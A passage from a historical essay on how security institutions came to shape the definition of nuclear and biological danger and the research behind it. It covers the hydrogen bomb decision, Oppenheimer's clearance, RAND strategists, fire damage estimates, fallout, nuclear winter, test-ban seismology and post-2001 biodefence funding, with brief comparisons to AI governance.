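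The failure still weakened the scientists at home. They had described a danger that only an international agreement could remove, and none was reached. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker body, was not founded until 1957, and until then anyone with a plan that the United States could carry out alone had an advantage.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the Commission asked its advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse the proposal. They gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. They were alarmed that its explosive power had no natural limit, since a designer could increase it by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

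Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a super bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought American instruments could probably detect anyone who broke the pledge by testing. The majority also argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

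The commissioners passed this advice on in a memorandum, writing that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission" (printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

The president was entitled to reject the committee's advice, and scientists disagreed among themselves. Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb for years. But secrecy narrowed the debate. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, yet its report stayed secret until the 1970s. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was finally able to discuss it in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), 25 years after the president's decision. He judged that the committee had been basically correct.

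### Oppenheimer's clearance

Security officials had always worried about Oppenheimer's past because his wife, his brother and his former fiancée had been Communists. The Commission knew this when it cleared him in 1947, with support from senior officials. Hostility toward him grew after the advice on the hydrogen bomb, especially in the Air Force, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

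Oppenheimer gave the Air Force more reasons to be angry with him. In 1951 he worked on Project Vista, a study that recommended using atomic weapons against armies on the battlefield instead of against Soviet cities. Bombing those cities was the Air Force's main task. In 1953 he argued in *Atomic weapons and American policy*, later published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not really offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth.

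The government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, and he asked for a hearing. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read out the 1949 statement that a super bomb "should never be produced" and made Oppenheimer admit that he had opposed the whole programme, not only a rushed one. Edward Teller testified against him, as did David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who said that Project Vista had made him question Oppenheimer's loyalty. The Commission upheld the suspension in 1954.

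Oppenheimer might have lost his clearance over his Communist connections anyway, because security standards had tightened everywhere by then. But the Commission had accepted most of those connections seven years earlier, and Robb's questions show that policy advice now counted as evidence of whether someone could be trusted. The power to remove him came from the law that the scientists had welcomed in 1946. Without a clearance, he could still give lectures, but he couldn't see the data or attend the meetings. Summerscales concludes that his influence on nuclear policy was over.

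### The strategists at RAND

In 1945 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep scientists working for him after the war. He had $30 million left in his research budget and gave $10 million of it to a new group at the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. In 1948 the group became an independent non-profit, the RAND Corporation, but it still worked under an Air Force contract. Fred Kaplan's *Scientists At War* (American Heritage, 1983) describes RAND as a place where clever people had military secrets to study, no classes to teach and no officers giving them direct orders.

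RAND's analysts needed access to atomic information, as well as money, to become nuclear experts. The Atomic Energy Commission refused them the special clearances until July 1947, when General Curtis LeMay put pressure on it. RAND also started hiring economists and political scientists, who had no experience of building bombs but could ask what a country might do with them.

In December 1951 four RAND analysts began a secret study of the hydrogen bomb. On maps, they drew circles showing how far the blast and heat would reach. They estimated that 55 large bombs would destroy the 50 biggest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. One of the four, Jim Lipp, calculated that using the weapon against an invading army in Western Europe would kill nearly two million people even in the best case. He left the project after three weeks. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, concluded that bombing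 Soviet cities would amount to "national suicide", because the Soviet Union would do the same to American ones.

Oppenheimer's committee had looked at similar destruction and concluded that nobody should build the hydrogen bomb. Brodie and his colleagues were horrified too, but they hardly discussed whether to build it. They assumed that the Soviet Union could build one and that the United States had to have it first, which left the problem of how a country could sensibly use it or threaten to use it. Kaplan credits their briefings, one of which reached Truman in March 1952, with helping to win approval for the bomb and for the laboratory at Livermore. Since Truman had ordered work on the bomb two years earlier, the briefings can only have affected how hard the government pushed it.

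The idea of deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, was older than RAND's interest in it. Brodie wrote in 1946, before he worked there, that the main purpose of the military had been to win wars and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*). RAND turned this idea into detailed problems about aircraft, bases and warning times.

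The best-known example is a study of bomber bases led by Albert Wohlstetter. Suppose two countries each have 100 bombers parked on a few airfields, and a surprise raid by either could destroy 90 of the other's. Whoever attacks first nearly disarms the enemy, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike first. If better basing meant that 60 bombers would survive, striking first would gain much less. Deterring an attack by keeping enough weapons safe to retaliate is called second-strike deterrence. The atomic scientists saw the danger as the bombs themselves and the race to build more, while Wohlstetter saw it as a force that an enemy could destroy on the ground, which the United States could correct by itself, without a treaty.

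The Air Force had asked for the study in 1951. In a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, Wohlstetter said that the Air Force's bomber command adopted his main recommendation in October 1953. He estimated that the change saved $9 billion because the new system needed fewer bombers. If his account is right, putting security institutions in charge of nuclear danger had a benefit, because the change made both a surprise attack and a panicked response less likely.

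The study stayed secret until 1962. The British physicist P.M.S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had helped found the scientific study of military operations, attacked RAND around 1961 for relying on game theory, the mathematics behind the prisoner's dilemma. Wohlstetter replied that game theory had played no part in the base study and that Blackett knew nothing about it, because no foreigner was allowed to read it. Wohlstetter may well have been right, but secrecy had prevented one of the world's most qualified critics from reading the work he was criticizing.

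How much power the strategists had is disputed. The writer Thomas Powers, in the same exchange of letters, called their belief that they ran strategy a fantasy, because the military kept control of its war plans. Solly Zuckerman, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, agreed, and said that hardly any of the officials he had worked with read the strategists. Wohlstetter had his own work to defend, and Zuckerman had mostly seen British and NATO planning. But the public debate is what matters for defining the danger, and Powers conceded that the strategists dominated it. They also gained official posts in 1961, when Robert McNamara became defence secretary and brought several RAND analysts to the Pentagon.

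Gregg Herken, whose book *Counsels of War* had started the quarrel, used "expert" to mean anyone who had officially advised the government on nuclear weapons. He thought these experts disagreed less because of secret numbers than because of "deeply held and often unstated beliefs". If so, clearances and contracts gave some people authority over questions that secret information could not settle, such as how many deaths a threat could justify.

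### A takeover or a return?

The simple story still appears in popular accounts. A 2023 review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists praised the film *Oppenheimer* for showing how American leaders rejected the scientists' warnings and sought a short-term advantage over the Soviet Union. That fairly describes the hydrogen bomb decision, but it is an incomplete history of who came to define nuclear danger.

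Scientists were on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate, and RAND's physicists sided with Teller. Oppenheimer lost an argument about which nuclear weapons the country needed. Even the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb asked in the same report for studies of higher production of bomb material and for an "intensification" of work on battlefield atomic weapons.

Scientists never held most of the power they are supposed to have lost. The Army controlled the laboratories, the uranium and the secrets from 1942. Congress transferred them to civilian control in 1946 but kept the Army's secrecy rules, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* points out. Between 1945 and 1949, scientists were leading voices in public debate, and their private advice was respected. When security institutions reasserted themselves, they mostly regained control they had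 held a few years earlier. The word "takeover" fits only the authority to explain the danger, which passed from scientists who wanted a public debate to advisers whose standing depended on security clearances. AI differs in a way that matters to anyone using the nuclear case as a guide, because no army was running AI research before scientists raised the alarm in 2023.

Elite physicists regained influence with the president after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 and Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits scientists with an essential part in limiting nuclear tests and in keeping missile defences from setting off another arms race. The first major result was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, though Herken also gives much of the credit to Harold Macmillan,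 the British prime minister. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s.

These advisers worked inside the system of secrecy and sought limits on the arms race, a much smaller goal than the world authority proposed in 1946. They also depended on presidents to ask for their advice. Herken's later book, *Cardinal Choices*, describes presidents who sometimes took their science advisers' advice and sometimes ignored it. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

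## How security ownership changed nuclear research

The third premise is that the new owners changed nuclear research itself. This would not have been necessary for a policy disagreement, since scientists who wanted a public debate and strategists with security clearances could have disagreed while relying on the same research. The premise can be checked in five subjects.

| Subject | Question | Main source of money |
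| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | How much of a city would burn after a nuclear attack? | Air Force, later the Defense Nuclear Agency |
| Fallout | How much radiation from tests reached people, and did it harm them? | Atomic Energy Commission |
| Climate | Would smoke from burning cities cool the planet? | Universities and civilian science agencies |
| Seismology | Can distant instruments tell a nuclear test from an earthquake? | Defense Department |
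| Weapon safety | Could an accident or an intruder set off a bomb? | Atomic Energy Commission and armed forces |

### Fire damage

A nuclear explosion destroys a city mainly by blast and fire. The blast is a wave of high pressure that crushes buildings. The heat ignites paper, wood and furniture over a wide area, and if enough fires start at once, they can merge into a firestorm that kills everyone inside it. For decades, American war planners calculated blast damage in detail but left firestorms out of their damage estimates.

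Lynn Eden, a nuclear historian at Stanford University, set out to explain this in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). She opens with the example of a 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings, but within tens of minutes fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, cites her "very conservative estimate" that firestorms double the damage from modern nuclear weapons. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which researched weapons effects for the Pentagon, estimated that fire damage would reach two to five times as far as blast damage. Fire would therefore damage 4 to 25 times as much ground, since area grows with the square of the radius.

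The interest in blast dated from the Second World War, when American air commanders wanted to destroy specific factories and railway yards and needed to know what bombs did to particular buildings. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts were giving targets vulnerability numbers, which let them predict blast damage quite accurately. A Nevada test in March 1953 produced famous photographs of a house flying apart. The testers had made the house highly fire-resistant because a fire would have spoiled their blast measurements.

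Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, blames an "organizational frame", meaning the way an organisation defines its problems and decides what would count as a solution. She traces such frames to an organisation's history and goals, which determine the experts it recruits. The experts' knowledge then becomes part of its routines, which are hard to change. She recalls a military briefing on the nuclear war plan at which somebody asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer answered that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

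Nuclear war planners were warned that their damage estimates left out fire. In 1952, RAND analysts studying the hydrogen bomb expected a five-megaton bomb to start a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. When the armed forces drew up their first joint plan for nuclear war in 1960, the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, the head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, objected that it counted only blast. Burke pointed out that the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard for damage. Kistiakowsky thought the plan would lead to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill", because planners who underestimate the damage from each bomb will ask for too many. The targeting staff concluded in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and continued to count only blast.

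In the 1980s the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Defense Department, paid the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues to find a way to predict fire damage, which nuclear planners had left out of their damage estimates. Brode and Richard Small wrote in 1983 that such predictions could be as reliable as those for blast. But in the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the department's targeting staff, cancelled further work. He considered fire "gravy", an extra that planners didn't need to measure.

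Zimmerman (2005), in a review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, accused her of seeing a conspiracy where there was only inertia, and noted that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably before the 1980s. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued against a conspiracy. Brode (2005), in a letter with the same title, doubted that there had been a conspiracy but supported her book. Brode, who had spent the first few decades of his career on blast, recalled that civil engineers had helped to design the targeting method, while nobody with comparable knowledge of fire had taken part. He thought an equal early effort on fire might have changed the planning.

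Zimmerman is right about the calculations, but the Air Force lacked a method for calculating fire damage partly because it had paid people to develop one for blast. Fire may also be harder to predict. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, found that existing models still can't properly represent how fires start and spread in cities. Eden admits that other researchers disputed Brode's work and that she chose to treat the science as settled. Even if Brode was too confident, leaving fire out of the calculation amounted to assuming that it would add no damage, which nobody believed.

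### Fallout and health

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear tests and also paid for much of the research into whether they harmed people. Evidence of serious harm could have forced it to stop testing, so it had a conflict of interest from the start.

Fallout became a public issue in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. The Atomic Energy Commission published a report on fallout the following February. Many people criticised it as a biased defence of testing, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if the tests went on. Edward Teller answered that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did, which could have been true even if Pauling was right.

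The Commission's worst mistake was that its safety staff concentrated on radiation from the fallout around people and paid too little attention to contaminated milk. Fallout contains iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. A cow grazing a large area of contaminated grass takes in iodine and passes some of it into her milk. When a child drinks the milk, the iodine collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that weighs only a gram or two in a baby. The gland can therefore receive a high dose even where the radiation outdoors seems tolerable.

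Harold Knapp studied this problem for the Commission. In September 1962 he sent in a report on radioactive iodine. The covering memo (*Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*) is marked "Official use only". He followed the report in June 1963 with a paper on iodine in milk and human thyroids. Gordon Dunning, deputy director of the Commission's safety division, sent back a list of criticisms, and Dunning's superior endorsed all of them in a memo (Woodruff, 1963, *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*). By then Knapp had moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon. He replied in writing (Knapp, 1963) and sent copies to a special review committee under Wright Langham, a scientist at Los Alamos. Two months later, Knapp's report took up more than 150 pages in the record of congressional hearings on fallout.

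Researchers outside the Commission had meanwhile collected their own evidence. A group in Utah measured iodine-131 in local milk and in the people who drank it. In St Louis, a citizens' committee collected baby teeth to track strontium-90, another radioactive product of the tests, and sent a witness to the 1963 hearings. Public concern about fallout helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty that summer, after which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested only underground.

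The Commission's monitoring was useful, but it did not measure iodine separately. Between 1951 and 1958, a network of 40 to 95 stations caught fallout on sheets of sticky film. The film recorded beta radiation of every kind, so the National Cancer Institute later had to work out indirectly how much iodine had fallen on each county. The Institute estimated that the Nevada tests would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer. The range is so wide partly because nobody had measured the iodine at the time.

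Outsiders are still filling the gaps. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) combined government records of 94 tests with modern reconstructions of the weather. The researchers calculated that fallout from the first test, in July 1945, reached 46 states within ten days. Their result fits evidence from 1945, when packaging made in Indiana and Iowa for X-ray film turned out to be radioactive. They could do this only because officials had kept detailed records of the tests and eventually published them.

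The Commission kept some information secret for reasons that had little to do with enemies. A government inquiry examined how it responded to wartime experiments in which doctors injected patients with plutonium. The Department of Energy's *The AEC's Reaction* recounts that the Commission kept the injections secret, evidently because it worried about public relations and lawsuits.

### Nuclear winter

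Nuclear planners who ignored the effects of fire had no reason to consider smoke. In 1982 the journal *Ambio* invited the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks to contribute to a project on nuclear war sponsored by the Swedish Academy of Sciences. They estimated that smoke from huge wildfires could cut midday summer sunlight over half the Northern Hemisphere by a factor of 2 to 150.

A year later, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues added burning cities and calculated the effect on temperatures. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures in the interiors of northern continents fell to about −23°C. They called this nuclear winter. Several of them had studied the atmospheres of other planets, including dust storms on Mars, which cool the ground below. Turco worked for a defence contractor, but the idea didn't come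 from the laboratories that designed the weapons.

Those laboratories had the computers and the secret data to discover nuclear winter first. One reason they didn't may be that the armed forces mainly wanted to know what a bomb would do to its target. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* that the Defense Department's existing assessments cover only "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout. Effects that arrive weeks later and harm both sides do little to help planners choose targets. The idea was also unwelcome because if smoke from burning Soviet cities could ruin American harvests, even a successful surprise attack might destroy the attacker.

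However, civilian scientists also overlooked the smoke from burning cities. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war considered damage to the ozone layer but not smoke. Nobody needed a security clearance to realise that cities burn and that smoke blocks sunlight, yet the article in *Ambio* appeared 37 years after Hiroshima.

Later studies made the forecast less extreme. A 1985 National Research Council review assumed 180 million tonnes of smoke, and its models showed temperatures falling by 10°C to 20°C, which would still be catastrophic for farming. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory were among the strongest critics. Teller, the best known of them, said too much was uncertain, though he did not deny that the climate might cool.

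Ross finds that opinion still divides by employer, with university scientists expecting severe cooling and scientists at weapons laboratories doubting it. Both sides have modelled a regional war with 100 bombs, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper troposphere, and calculated that the world would cool by 1.25°C on average. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos simulated the fires and found that only about 0.2 million tonnes would rise above 12 kilometres, too little to change the climate noticeably. When the team instead put five million tonnes into the stratosphere, they also found substantial cooling, of up to 2°C. The two sides mostly agree about what soot does to the climate but disagree about how much of it gets high enough. One likely reason is that Reisner's team used the amount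 of fuel in a generic American suburb, which may burn very differently from a crowded city in India or Pakistan.

Ross argues that institutional interests have shaped these results, since the laboratories gain from an aggressive nuclear policy. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't show which side is wrong. Ross concedes that the scientists who warned of nuclear winter also had political aims. In 2025, the National Academies did not take a side and called for better data on what would burn in cities. Their study came through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, and its terms left out fallout.

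### Listening for explosions

Seismology, the study of earthquakes, gained more from security money than any of the other subjects. In 1958 American, Soviet and British experts met in Geneva to discuss whether they could police a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, Rainier, which the United States had carried out in Nevada the year before.

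The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the Rainier nuclear test no farther than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 2,300 miles, but the Alaskan recording it relied on was also weak evidence. National loyalties affected the science too. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

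In March 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, roughly 25 times the national support of about $0.7 million that the field had been receiving in the United States. The government paid that amount, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the programme, called Vela Uniform.

Money from Vela Uniform helped turn seismology into a modern science. Until then, each institution had kept its own paper records, which outsiders rarely saw. The program paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations that all recorded in the same format. Scientists used the network's earthquake data to support plate tectonics, the theory of moving plates that transformed geology in the 1960s.

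The new research also showed that officials had greatly exaggerated how hard it would be to police a test ban. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

Part of the error was in the formula relating an explosion's yield (*Y*, in kilotons) to the magnitude (*m*) of its signal. In 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The table shows the yield this limit would allow under formulas from three years.

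| Year and test site | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959, Nevada | *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | About 19 kilotons |
| 1981, Nevada | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | About 10 kilotons |
| 1992, main Soviet site | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | About 2.5 kilotons |

American officials thought their proposed limit would let the Soviet Union keep testing bombs more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. At the site the Soviet Union later used, it would have allowed only bombs about an eighth as powerful as the officials believed.

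According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Yet governments did not conclude a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has never come into force. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a seismologist recalls resistance to the idea that seismology could detect tests, particularly within the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had run Vela Uniform under its earlier name, ARPA.

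### Safer weapons and hidden accidents

Crews could store the earliest atomic bombs fairly safely because they kept the nuclear material separate and inserted it during flight. In the 1950s designers began to seal everything inside the weapon. This created a new danger, because a crash or fire could set off the shell of ordinary explosive with the nuclear core already inside it.

For a full nuclear explosion, the shell has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. Designers at the weapons laboratories therefore worked towards one-point safety, which means that if the explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. They tested their designs by setting off weapons in the desert in ways that imitated accidents. Philippe and colleagues count six such safety tests in Nevada that produced no nuclear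 yield but scattered plutonium nearby.

The laboratories also developed coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. Members of Congress had visited NATO bases in 1960 and worried about how easily somebody could take or use the American bombs there. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. Many officers disliked the locks because they added a part that could fail when the president ordered a weapon's use. The Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

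One-point safety mattered in January 1968, when a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland. The ordinary explosive in the bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this crash and many smaller incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

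Sagan had to piece together many such incidents from declassified files. He argued that the armed forces learned less from them than they could have. Officers had careers to protect, rival commands guarded their reputations, and secrecy kept units from hearing about each other's mistakes. He doubted that even a well-run organisation would learn enough under these conditions to prevent every serious accident.

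In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. His note became public in 2013.

In 1990 three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reviewed the safety of the US nuclear arsenal for a congressional committee. They reported that new computer models showed a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion for some warheads than experts had believed. The weapons laboratories had built those models and tested secret warhead designs with them. No outside group could have done this work, but the problem became public only after pressure from Congress.

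### Did military money redirect physics?

Around 1950, nearly all federal money for physics research at American universities came from the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Historians disagree about how this money affected the discipline. Paul Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) argued that it had redirected physics towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. Forman wrote that physicists thought they were following their own curiosity, but that their patrons had influenced what they found interesting.

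One of his main examples was the maser, the forerunner of the laser, which Townes and his students built at Columbia University in 1954. The armed forces funded research at Columbia because they wanted sources of shorter radio waves, and Townes thought of the maser while looking for such a source.

Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman was assuming a purer physics from which the real one had strayed, and he saw no reason to believe in one. Physicists have always worked on what their time and their patrons made possible, and Cold War money also paid for particle accelerators and other research with no obvious military use. Physicists also advised the government on what to fund, so they helped create the demands that Forman thought controlled them.

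It is possible to show that security institutions influenced research even though, as Kevles rightly says, nobody can know what physicists would have studied in 1955 without the Cold War. A nuclear bomb causes both blast and fire, but the Air Force carefully measured blast while a string of senior officials told it that fire mattered. In seismology, the budget before 1960 gives a fair idea of what the field would have looked like without the Pentagon.

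### What the owners needed to know

Security institutions paid for research on effects they needed to understand and thought they could calculate, but need seems to have mattered more. In 1959 the signals from underground tests were at least as uncertain as the behaviour of large fires. Officials still spent millions of dollars making the signals easier to interpret, because they wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. War planners could destroy their targets without understanding fire, and they gave its unpredictability as a reason not to study it.

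Secrecy tended to make mistakes last longer. Anybody with the right instruments could test milk for fallout, and the Atomic Energy Commission faced a public challenge within about a dozen years of the first Nevada tests. War planners, whose calculations few people could see, were still counting only blast damage after the Cold War ended. Nuclear winter fits this pattern less well, because open science overlooked it for almost as long.

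The third premise holds best for fire and seismology, where security institutions clearly decided which questions received money. It also holds for fallout, although a scientist working for the Commission did some of the most important research against its interests. It is weakest for nuclear winter. Other owners would not necessarily have produced better research overall, since nobody had offered seismologists $18 million a year to study earthquakes before the Pentagon wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

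## Biology after the anthrax letters of 2001

Nuclear weapons are an awkward test of the second and third premises, because building them took scarce uranium, huge factories and an army. Biology is closer to AI because its tools are fairly cheap, most of its researchers are civilians, and people can catch the same disease from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. After somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, fear of terrorism brought biologists a lot of money and many new rules, and changed what they studied. Biology therefore fits the third premise well, but it fits the second less well because most of the money went to the health department rather than to security agencies.

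### Where the money went

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mostly of livestock, that often kills people who inhale its spores. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least five envelopes containing spores went through the U.S. mail in September and October 2001. At least 22 people developed anthrax, and five of them died.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) puts federal spending on such work, including military programmes, at $1.3 billion in the 2001 budget year and almost $5 billion in 2002. The total for 2005 was $9.5 billion, although $2.5 billion of that was an advance to Project BioShield, a multi-year fund for buying vaccines and drugs.

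Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion in civilian biodefence funding alone from 2001 to 2014. Only $13.9 billion of this, about 18%, went to programmes solely for biodefence. The rest went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as hospital emergency planning and basic research on infection. Officials may have labelled some of this work "biodefence" because the label attracted money, so the totals probably exaggerate how far biology shifted towards countering terrorism.

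The Department of Health and Human Services received about two-thirds of the $78.8 billion. The Department of Homeland Security received about 15%, even though, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, Congress had given the department many public-health duties when creating it in 2002.

The Bush administration had decided to give about $1.5 billion a year for biodefense research to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Defense Department or Homeland Security, according to the *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The administration chose NIH, the main civilian funder of medical research, and the money went to NIAID, which is part of NIH. Panels of researchers from universities, companies and government then helped write the research plan. Health scientists therefore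 decided how to spend money that politicians had set aside for defense against terrorism.

### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni, signed by more than 750 microbiologists. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organised it. The signatories, who had counted NIAID grants in two periods, accused NIH of moving money from common diseases to rare ones that a terrorist might use, and called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities".

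| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 |
| Model microbes, which biologists study to learn how bacteria work | 490 | 289 |
| Disease-causing microbes unrelated to biodefence | 627 | 457 |

Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 of NIH's own scientists joined the protest. *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes a *Washington Post* editorial that criticised the protesting microbiologists for failing to understand the implications of what security officials believed about al-Qaeda. On that view, expertise in bacteria did not qualify the scientists to judge how much the country should spend on defending against them.

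NIAID replied that the biodefence money was new and had not been taken from other research. Its budget for everything else had grown from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. It also found faults in the letter's figures. The signatories had looked at grants from only four review panels, although as many as 30 handled this kind of research. They had searched a database of project summaries, where a word like "plague" appears even in summaries of projects unrelated to plague bacteria. And their second period was eight months shorter than their first.

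The point about the eight months is correct but makes only a modest difference. Scaling the second period up to five years reduces the fall for model microbes from 41% to 32%, and the fall for other disease-causing microbes from 27% to 16%. The missing panels matter more. NIAID's full count shows non-biodefence research grants rising from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then falling to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the decline in non-biodefence grants to the rising cost of each grant while its budget was flat.

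Both sides could be right, as could the critics and defenders of the invented AI Safety Office. Work unrelated to biodefence fell from 98% of NIAID's budget in 2000 to 61% in 2005, but the amount of money for it rose by half. Congress would probably not have voted an extra $1.5 billion a year for research on ordinary bacteria. But new money does not quickly produce experienced microbiologists, and those who take up anthrax have less time for their earlier research.

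NIAID also defined biodefence broadly. Its list of more than 50 organisms included tuberculosis, influenza and salmonella, and its spending on salmonella research rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004. If any subject suffered, it was probably basic research on model microbes, which had the steepest fall in the letter's figures, although NIAID counted more grants for bacterial physiology overall. Leonard Cole of Rutgers, who reviewed a decade of biodefence for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reported that the numbers were too "convoluted" for a clear verdict.

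### Who may keep a dangerous germ

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. He had faked a laboratory's letterhead to open an account with the supplier. No law barred Americans from owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors could charge him only with wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules on dangerous pathogens to this case. Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed them.

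From 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before sending or receiving any of 42 "select agents", germs and toxins that could do severe harm to the public. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shared it did not need to tell anyone. The FBI discovered the gap in 2001, when it asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain from the letters and got a list that was probably incomplete.

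Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, in three main ways:

- *Registration.* A laboratory must register to possess or use a select agent, as well as to transfer one, and must admit inspectors.
- *Background checks.* It must give the government the names and fingerprints of everyone with access. The Justice Department screens them, and the law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the State Department says support terrorism.
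- *Controlled transfers.* The government approves and tracks each shipment.

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and over 13,000 people had approval. For human diseases, the Justice Department reports the result of its check, but health officials decide whether to grant access.

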